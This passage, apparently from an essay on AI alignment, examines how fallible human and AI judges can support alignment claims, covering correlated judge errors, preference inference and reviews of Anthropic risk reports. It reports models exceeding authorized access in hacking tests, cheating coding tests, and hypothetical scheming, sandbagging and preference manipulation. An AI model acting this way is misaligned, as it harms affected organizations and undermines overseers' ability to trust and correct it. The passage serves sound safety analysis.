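Another way to protect a debate is debate-by-jury, in which several people judge it. Voudouris (2026) proposes this in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* but calls it a partial remedy, because juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated and can amplify errors that jurors share.

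Suppose each of five jurors is right 80% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the 5% of questions that involve a bias they share. Apart from that bias, their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote will then be more accurate than a single juror on most questions, but less accurate on the questions that involve the bias.

| | One juror | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
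| Ordinary questions (95%) | 80% | 94% |
| Questions that touch the bias (5%) | 30% | 16% |
| All questions | 78% | 90% |

A dishonest debater who can steer the argument towards the bias will do better against the jury than against one juror, even though the jury looks like a great improvement in a test on typical questions. The jurors may not notice the bias. In the manipulated debates that Liu and colleagues ran, only 13 of 194 written explanations directly mentioned one. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds should help, unless nearly everybody has the bias.

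Developers could more easily assemble juries of AI judges, and several experiments in 2026 measured how independent such judges are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

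Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, using the average correlation *φ* between the errors of each pair of judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

With *k* = 9 judges and *φ* = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

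Other studies also found little gain from combining verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small model was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with five, and mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), juries of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge. On 83 questions that this judge had confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of the answers labeled correct may be wrong, which would make the judges' errors look more alike than they are.

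People appear to be more independent than the models. On the sentence task, Kohli reports 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 for the models. But the correct answer for each pair was whatever most of 100 people had said. If nearly everyone misread a sentence in the same way, the misreading would count as correct, so this comparison can't detect the shared errors that would lead a human jury to the wrong answer.

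## Should human judgment be the target of alignment?

Kohli's test of AI judges counted the majority's answer as the correct one, which is risky for questions of logic. But there may be no other standard for whether a joke is funny or a letter of condolence is kind. If so, human judgment is both the target of alignment and evidence about it, and it is unclear what would count as a mistaken judgment.

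One answer is that no judgment is mistaken, because ratings define success. On this view, the rater who scored the same friendly greeting at 10, 50 and 100 was right all three times, which some developers might accept. But hardly anyone accepts that an AI system would be a complete success if it flattered or frightened people into giving it top marks, which also follows.

Proposals that aim at human judgment therefore nearly always keep some notion of error. They also need one if AI is to do better than people. As Christiano points out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a perfect model of an expert's behavior only lets a system imitate the expert. To improve on the expert, the system needs a way to separate the expert's mistakes from the decisions it should copy.

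*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a system cannot work out people's preferences by watching them, however long it watches, without built-in assumptions about what they want or how they reason.

### Four explanations of the same choices

The code rater from earlier must choose between a tidy program that crashes and a messy one that works. They pick the tidy one unless they can run the programs, in which case they pick the messy one.

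Armstrong and Mindermann divide any explanation of such behavior into two parts. A reward function gives every action in every situation a value, according to how much the person wants it. A planner turns those values into choices, and contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces the behavior. At least four explanations fit the rater:

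| Explanation | Value of tidy and messy when the rater can't run them | Value of tidy and messy when the rater can run them | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the higher value |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the lower value |
| Habit, with no goal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the values |
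| Wants working code | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Tests the programs if possible, and otherwise goes by tidiness |

All four explanations predict the same choices, but they differ on which choices are mistakes. Under the rational and habit explanations the rater never makes a mistake, and under the anti-rational explanation every choice is a mistake. The last explanation is the only one under which picking the program that crashes is a mistake and picking the one that works is sensible.

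An AI system designed to help the rater would also behave differently depending on which explanation it used. It would supply tidy, broken code whenever the rater couldn't test it if it assumed the rater was rational, but if it assumed the rater was anti-rational, it would supply broken code whenever the rater could test it.

Observing more of a person's behavior would not help a system infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, if only by ignoring the reward function. So behavior alone cannot rule out any goal. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

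Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case that may seem less contrived than the anti-rational rater, in which two opposite goals are both believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

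Most people would settle the question by watching Alice on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that doing this already assumes a great deal about how goals and beliefs lead to actions. They also consider looking inside Alice's head. If she were a computer program with a variable for her chance of winning, we could see how she used it, but only after establishing that the variable meant what its name suggested.

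### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

Any explanation that fits a person's behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior. If that description takes a million bits, the rational explanation needs the same million bits plus a few instructions to give a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest value. The anti-rational and habit explanations are about as short, so these three empty explanations are among the simplest that fit.

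The believable explanation has to include more, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of people's mistakes would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that all this would take many extra bits. Part of their evidence is that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

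The conjecture could be false and the problem would remain. Let *p* be the true planner and *R* the true reward function. Define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

The reversed pair predicts the same behavior as the true pair, and its program is hardly any longer because it only adds two minus signs. So even if the believable explanation were the simplest, we could not use simplicity to tell a person who clumsily pursues a goal from one who clumsily avoids it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this problem. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which a favored explanation took a single character.

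### How much does a developer have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People constantly attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and their attributions often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observing behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough to infer people's goals from their behavior.

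Christiano is less hopeful. In his "easy goal inference problem", a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, because the answer depends almost entirely on the model of people's mistakes, and nobody knows how to write one.

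The usual model treats a person as a rational chooser with some noise added. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a choice *c* depends on its expected value *E*[*U*(*c*)] and a rationality parameter *β*:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* · *E*[*U*(*c*)])

If *β* is 0, the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. Suppose working code is worth 1 to the rater, crashing code is worth 0 and *β* is 2. The rater will then pick the working program about 88% of the time. No positive value of *β* makes the worse option more likely than the better one. The formula allows only for random error, so if a systematic error leads the rater to pick the tidy, broken program nine times out of ten, a system using the formula must infer that the rater prefers broken programs.

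Christiano accepts that simple models of human error are good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what people really want wasn't well defined than to answer it. A strong deflationary account would be a result of that kind.

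Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is enough to start from a fairly modest assumption, that people make reasonably good use of limited time and mental effort. This idea is known as resource rationality. Acting from habit saves the effort of planning, and judging code by its tidiness is a sensible shortcut for someone who can't run it. A system that assumes this will give more weight to choices people make after longer thought, so it will favor the explanation that the rater wants working code. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a system along these lines in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. It models people as planning a little, acting and then planning again, and it can infer what they were trying to do even when their plans fail.

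Resource rationality seems to deal well with the anti-rational rater, whom nobody thought was real, but it helps less when a person has two real wants that conflict. For example, someone might decide on Monday to skip dessert on Friday, and then eat it. Monday's decision may have involved more thought, but on Friday the person knew how hungry they were and what was on the menu. A developer who calls one of these choices the mistake must take a view about how people ought to live, and resource rationality doesn't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that redefining biases as sensible uses of limited resources tends to assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

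### Ratings, reflection and roles

If an office worker leaves a meeting furious and asks an AI assistant to write a resignation letter insulting their manager, the right response depends on which human judgments the assistant is supposed to match.

**Current ratings.** If the target is whatever the user would rate highly at that moment, the assistant should write the letter and make it sting. This target assumes almost nothing about human depth, because a rating exists as soon as somebody gives one. But the rating depends partly on how developers ask for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two convey the same information. The research also shows that people express different preferences when asked to choose between options,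 rate them or price them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that ratings record a single moment, while users and the world keep changing.

A system that aims at people's current preferences can also do better by changing the people. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how little encouragement this takes. Suppose a system can help a person achieve their present goals to a value of 0.5. Alternatively, it can manipulate the person into wanting something trivial, which scores 1 by the new goals and 0.498 by the old ones. If the system thinks there is even a 1% chance that the new goals count as what the person really wants, the expected value of manipulation is:

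0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498 ≈ 0.503

That is slightly more than 0.5, so the system manipulates.

**Idealized judgment.** The assistant could instead aim at what the user would want after calming down, learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) extends this idea to humanity. Its target is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Christiano has suggested versions in which a hypothetical person can deliberate for as long as they like and choose what to read and experience.

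These proposals give "error" a clear meaning, since a judgment is mistaken if the person would drop it on reflection. But they assume much more about people, either that reflection would uncover underlying values or that different sensible ways of reflecting would at least end in roughly the same place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think idealization works when people's preferences change because they learn something. It works less well when someone takes up a new way of life and comes to care about different things, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If the deliberation is very long, the hypothetical person might also work out that they are hypothetical and start answering in their own interest instead of the real person's.

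**Norms for a role.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a third target, the standards that suit the role an AI system occupies. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know everything the user wants, and that it helps inform hard choices but leaves them to the user. It also gives the user's values some priority over a momentary request, and it respects other people. Such an assistant might write a firm letter without the insults, suggest waiting until morning to send it, and let the user decide.

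They argue that RLHF already works like this, although it is usually described as matching human preferences. Developers ask raters to judge a reply against a standard, such as how well it follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, and don't normally ask what the raters would personally enjoy.

If that is right, a rating is evidence about whether an output meets the standard, and a rater can be wrong in the ordinary sense. The rater who prefers the tidy program has misapplied the standard of good code. This brings back all the difficulties with systematic error, which a role-based target does not solve. But a developer can at least look for the errors, because the standard exists apart from any single rating.

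This target assumes little about people's private wants, but it does assume that they can agree on standards and apply them fairly consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, which would be slow and contentious. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that talk of "human values" hides this step. On his view, it makes little sense to call a system aligned without specifying for whom, how closely and what harm it does to others. In the letter example, those others include the manager who receives it.

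### If there is nothing to extrapolate

The evidence for Chater's thesis that people have no hidden beliefs or motives is stronger for the reasons people give than for their preferences. If the thesis were also true of preferences, asking what the furious worker would want after reflection would be like asking what color Anna Karenina's childhood bedroom was. Several answers would fit the story equally well, and there would be no fact for any of them to match. If one process of reflection led to resignation and another to an apology, neither result would be a wrong extrapolation of the worker's values.

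Some evidence suggests that reflection can be unstable in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. If people's views about what counts as a mistake depend on which argument they have just heard, idealization lacks a stable standard for correcting their other views.

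In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raises a related worry that doesn't depend on Chater's account. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. They may work tolerably in familiar situations but give erratic answers elsewhere. If so, even a well-meaning AI system could corrupt them by accident. Idealization makes this worry more pressing because it relies on the judgments people would reach under conditions no one has experienced, such as after a thousand years of thought.

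Unlike an image classifier, people can stop, notice that a conclusion feels wrong and reason about it explicitly. Such reasoning has served them well in conditions very unlike those in which they evolved. But a persuasive bad argument may mislead even someone who reasons carefully, much as the altered picture of a gorilla misleads a classifier. Gut feeling and argument can also be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe.

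There are two good replies to the claim that there is nothing to idealize. One is that people can build values through reflection even if they don't find them ready-made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two until they have to decide. But they already cared about freedom and security, and any preference they form will come from weighing those concerns, though they may improvise the weighing. In the model Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other if they can, and then decides.

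This reply supports only a looser kind of idealization. If the weighing could reasonably go either way, reflection leads to a range of acceptable answers. An AI system could act on what the answers have in common and leave the rest to the person. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly relies on wishes that would converge.

Kanwal and Tran go further and make the process of forming values the target of alignment. They want AI systems to influence people's values only in ways that keep those values coherent, grounded in evidence, safe from manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. This fits the psychology well, but acceptance on reflection is one more judgment that a system can influence. In the research they review, making a choice tends to strengthen people's liking for what they chose, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If AI influence works similarly,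 it will be strongest on values that people hold weakly or are unsure of, which is where the deflationary account is closest to the truth.

The other reply is that public norms and reasons are more stable than private wants. A customer's opinion of a memory supplement may change between the shop door and the counter. But the rule that a pharmacist must not hide a dangerous side effect is written into professional codes and taught to new pharmacists, and customers can appeal to it when someone breaks it. The rule doesn't depend on what any one customer or pharmacist would say if asked, so it would persist even if every mind were flat. People still apply such rules inconsistently, as did the rater who gave opposite harm scores to equivalent requests about a reactor.

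Role norms therefore seem the best of the three targets for today's assistants, because they remain a workable target even if the strongest deflationary claim is true. But some norms are oppressive, and a system that follows them will do harm. Norms for pharmacists and secretaries may also give little guidance to a system that runs thousands of companies, since nobody has held that role.

### Values that came from evolution

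A value can be deep, stable and almost universal and still be wrong. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments for this, which are a problem for alignment even if people do have the deep, stable values that Chater says they lack.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped many human values, and it favored whatever helped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not it was morally right. So the fact that people hold these values is poor evidence that the values are correct.

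Some of these arguments concern a single set of values, such as the desire for revenge or the habit of putting one's own species first, while others concern all of morality. If the most ambitious version were sound, nobody could even make a reasonable guess at what AI should aim for. Dale and Saad consider the sweeping versions the least plausible and stress that all of these arguments are controversial. But even an unsound argument may reasonably lower people's confidence in a value, and it may also change what an AI system does.

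Switching to another target doesn't avoid the problem:

- Current preferences contain whatever biases evolution produced, and a system that matches them will act on those biases.
- If people would want to take the origins of their values into account on reflection, a system that aims at idealized preferences must do so too.
- If the target is whatever a fair procedure selects, the arguments may affect who takes part. Suppose people exclude digital minds from a vote because of instincts that evolved for dealing with rival groups. Then the exclusion itself looks suspect.

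Holding that moral truth is simply what people would accept after reflection helps less than it seems to, Dale and Saad argue, because people's current moral beliefs could still be mistaken. Someone may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but discard that belief after reflecting on its evolutionary origin. The original belief would then be mistaken even though the standard consists entirely of human attitudes.

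They advise that an AI system should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to such arguments. An unsuitable change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, and even a suitable one won't make a dangerous system safe. A system that changes too little can still improve later if people can correct it.

One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In an imagined test, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenter shows them invented data suggesting that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. The design works in this case if at least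 one of them votes no.

Dale and Saad do not report running the test. The design depends on the members making different errors, but Kohli's nine models from seven companies were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so three copies of one model with different instructions might protect people less than they appear to. As Dale and Saad acknowledge, the design also assumes that inaction is safe, which is not true on a highway.

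### Who would recognize good philosophy?

Dai also worries that people are bad at philosophy and that alignment may require them to be good at it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that because philosophers have not settled what values are, a competent thinker, whether a person or an AI system, should be uncertain about them. But a system that takes the possibility of an objective morality seriously cannot be completely sure that it should serve humans, who may well be wrong about that morality. Training that pushes the system towards certainty on this point may distort its philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. Accepting human correction raises a similar problem, because the people correcting the system may be wrong about very important matters.

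The argument treats the AI system as a single agent whose philosophical conclusions affect what it does. One commenter suggests dividing the work among systems: some would research philosophy without acting on it, others would plan on behalf of people, and others would only follow instructions. This would reduce the conflict, but people would still have to decide which research to believe, and Dai doubts that they can.

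Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that people already know many things they can't check directly, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old, and developers could plausibly copy into AI systems whatever lets people know them. The blogger also describes a plan that relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems and train some that were slightly better than themselves, then those systems could grade the next generation, and so on. In another plan, from Carl Shulman, developers would train many highly capable systems to reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system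 on moral questions.

Both plans resemble scalable oversight and share its weaknesses. People in the oversight experiments often failed to recognize errors even on questions with known answers, and in philosophy the graders would have no known answers to check against. They would have to reward arguments for seeming good, which is how the mathematics solver learned to fool its judge. Shulman's plan avoids this problem for checkable questions. But as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, good reasoning may not be enough in ethics if it starts from the wrong intuitions, and success in physics wouldn't show whether a system had the right ones.

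In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview from the research group Forethought, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems is bound to lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Another Forethought interview discusses the possibility that people will select against moral conclusions that strike them as weird, and so lock in something mediocre. Selecting this way would probably remove a lot of nonsense, but if respectable philosophers had done it in 1700, they might also have removed the case against slavery.

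## What can support an alignment claim when the judges are fallible?

In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of its own models' misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument for this into eight smaller claims, some of which are much easier to test than others.

Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Researchers can partly test this by giving a model hard tasks and seeing whether it succeeds. Anthropic also claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects everything they do. No test measures this directly, so Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, and it examines how these models were trained and how they behave.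 Experts then have to judge how much this evidence reveals about a goal that nobody has observed.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. The reviewers, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

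A reader can reasonably accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. We can be sure a toddler won't rob a bank without knowing what the toddler intends, because a toddler isn't able to. Fallible judges can also assess a model's abilities more reliably than its intentions, because a model either completes a task or doesn't.

Still, measuring ability takes some judgment too. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5, one of the models the claim covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend. A model might also do badly on purpose, and Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among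 the limitations of its report.

An argument that relies on a model's limited ability also stops holding as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

METR had been similarly suspicious of expert impressions in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was little evidence of the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone,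 METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because later tests had shown what the model couldn't do, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

### Errors in AI-written safety research

Developers increasingly use AI agents to do the research behind claims like these. Under one plan, each generation of agents would study whether the next is safe, and people would hand over more of the work each time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They give four main reasons why reviewers may miss errors in AI-written research more often than in human research:

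- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model in the test what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer who is used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name.
- Some future arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all.
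- Agents that share the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate people.

They add that agents can produce research faster than people can review it carefully.

The evidence for the first reason is fairly good, since the programming model that learned to pass two easy tests also became harder for people to judge. The fourth fits what Kohli found about nine AI judges. The second could make errors harder or easier to notice, because a mistake no person would make is sometimes obvious. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch. For example, when developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Their argument is mostly about what happens when tasks become harder to check.

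### When sound papers add up to a bad conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how language models work, namely that a model's behavior comes from a character it has learned to play.

Suppose that before reading the papers, a developer thinks scheming and not scheming are equally likely. If the theory is right, each paper's result is twice as likely from an agent that isn't scheming. A developer who treats the papers as independent will multiply these together:

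odds of scheming = (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

That is a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose there is a one in five chance that the theory is wrong, and that in that case a scheming agent would produce the same ten results as a harmless one. The odds are then:

0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201

This is a probability of about 17%. Adding 90 more papers that share the assumption would leave it about the same, although the evidence would look much stronger.

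Anthropic's report faces a version of this problem. It rates unknown, pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of four grounds, and as "very unlikely" overall. The overall rating is reasonable if the four grounds are independent. But if Anthropic's tests can't detect some kind of misalignment, its experience with earlier models and its assessment of current ones will both be falsely reassuring. The overall rating therefore depends on how likely such a shared failure is, and no one has a record of past cases from which to estimate that.

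Bowkis and colleagues say debate and similar oversight methods don't yet solve this, because they break a question into parts and have no good way to recombine uncertain parts that depend on one another. They suggest, among other things, having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture as much of its information as possible, which people could then check properly. A second agent would score the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. This would make reviewers' work more manageable, but studies that reproduce the original conclusions will also reproduce any mistakes in them.

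### AI reviewers and planted flaws

Another way to cope with the volume is to have AI systems do the reviewing. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems judge experimental designs in *Tampered ML*. They took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers and had a language model write two descriptions of each, one faithful to the paper and one with a planted flaw. For example, the flawed design might change two things at once, so that nobody could tell which had caused the result. A typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed only 2% of the text.

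The AI judges saw each of 1,858 pairs of designs twice, in opposite orders, and succeeded on a pair only if they picked the sounder design both times. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 picked the sounder design in about 66% of individual presentations, but did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

These scores need adjusting in both directions. Ebadian and colleagues left out pairs that several models had found easy, which lowers the scores. They also estimate that only 86% of the planted flaws were real and serious, based on a sample examined by reviewers with graduate training in the field. A perfect judge who guessed on the rest would score about 90%, so Opus 5 was closer to the maximum than it first seems. However, real reviewers rarely have a clean copy to compare with. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it scored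 the sound one higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not test unaided people, so it can't show whether human reviewers would do better.

The models often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. They preferred flawed designs that were more specific, more open about their procedure or closer to common practice. One model identified that the captions in a design leaked information to the method under test, but judged the design better because it disclosed the leak.

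Similarly, the doctors who examined Hodgkin's biopsies scored the separate features well but combined them badly. A similar remedy also helped the models, which chose better on a harder set of 896 pairs when they first received a separate review of each design, with the problems sorted by severity. Telling them that one of the designs was flawed helped too, but a reviewer of real research wouldn't know that.

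### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, some checks hardly depend on a reviewer's impression. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that AI systems already make. A computer can catch these errors if the author writes the proof in a form the computer can verify.

Lean is one such language. The author, human or AI, writes both the theorem and the proof in it, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The argument's confidence or elegance doesn't affect the result, and the program will reject a step with the wrong sign even if a tired expert would have accepted it. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on this program without having to trust the system that wrote the proof.

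People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers to serve as exceptions. An easier mistake is to forget that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's ordinary counting numbers, which have no negatives, and someone who does so may prove a theorem about the wrong thing. Reading the theorem is usually much quicker than reading the proof, although the definitions the theorem uses can be long.

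The same method works for programs. The billing program in the Python study ignored refunds. A developer could require a proof that the balance always equals charges minus refunds, and no such proof exists for the faulty program. But if the developer forgot to mention refunds in the requirement, the faulty program might satisfy it. People still have to judge whether the requirement is right, but a second person has a much better chance of spotting the omission in one line than in thousands of lines of code.

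Nobody knows how to write such a requirement for an alignment claim. "This model has no hidden goals" isn't a formal statement about the billions of numbers that make up a neural network, and people don't agree on what it means even in ordinary words. Developers could prove narrower claims about the software around a model, such as that the software never passes on a certain command. Such a proof would be useful even if the model's goals were terrible.

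### Testing by results

When an alignment claim can't be proved, observing what the model does can sometimes provide evidence. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. These runs don't refute the July claim, which was about catastrophes, but they are direct evidence, rather than an inference from how the model came across, of unwanted behavior in a model that the claim covers.

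Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. A model that misbehaved in 1% of runs, a rate far too high if the misbehavior were catastrophic, would still get through 43 runs without a fault about 65% of the time (0.99⁴³ ≈ 0.65).

A clean record may also mean that nobody has looked in the right place. In a March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had been using it for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that in January an early version of that model had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found out only months later, after it searched more of its records. The January incident doesn't contradict METR's premise, which was about public use, but it shows that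 the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Hidden goals are especially hard to test for by looking at results. A system waiting for a good opportunity will behave like a harmless one until it comes, and developers can't safely give the system a real chance to take over just to see what it does. Practice models with planted goals, which researchers call "model organisms", are a partial substitute. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that these provide "a testing ground for iteration".

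### Can the institutions of science help?

Scientists regularly discover truths that no single judge could have confirmed. Each of the institutions that make this possible is hard to apply in AI research when a system may have hidden goals.

Peer review is the most familiar kind of support for an alignment claim, and probably the least helpful. It rewards work that reviewers like, and psychologists have learned from failed replications that reviewers liked a lot of work that was wrong. Training an AI system to satisfy reviewers would again rely on fallible judges.

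Prediction markets let people profit from a good idea before the evidence for it arrives, and developers could similarly reward AI systems for arguments that improve forecasts. But a bet can be settled only if the evidence eventually arrives. A bet on whether a model has a hidden goal might never be settled, or might be settled only after a catastrophe that no bettor survived.

A lot of scientific progress also comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and honestly report what failed. This may be the most important ingredient, and it is the one we can't assume here, because the research is supposed to establish whether the AI system is honest.

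Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that correcting mistakes takes time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers kept building on ideas until the bad ones failed, and the decades of error hurt hardly anyone. But a developer who is wrong about whether a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

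### Why people might keep control anyway

Some reasons for giving people the authority to correct AI systems or shut them down don't assume that people have good judgment.

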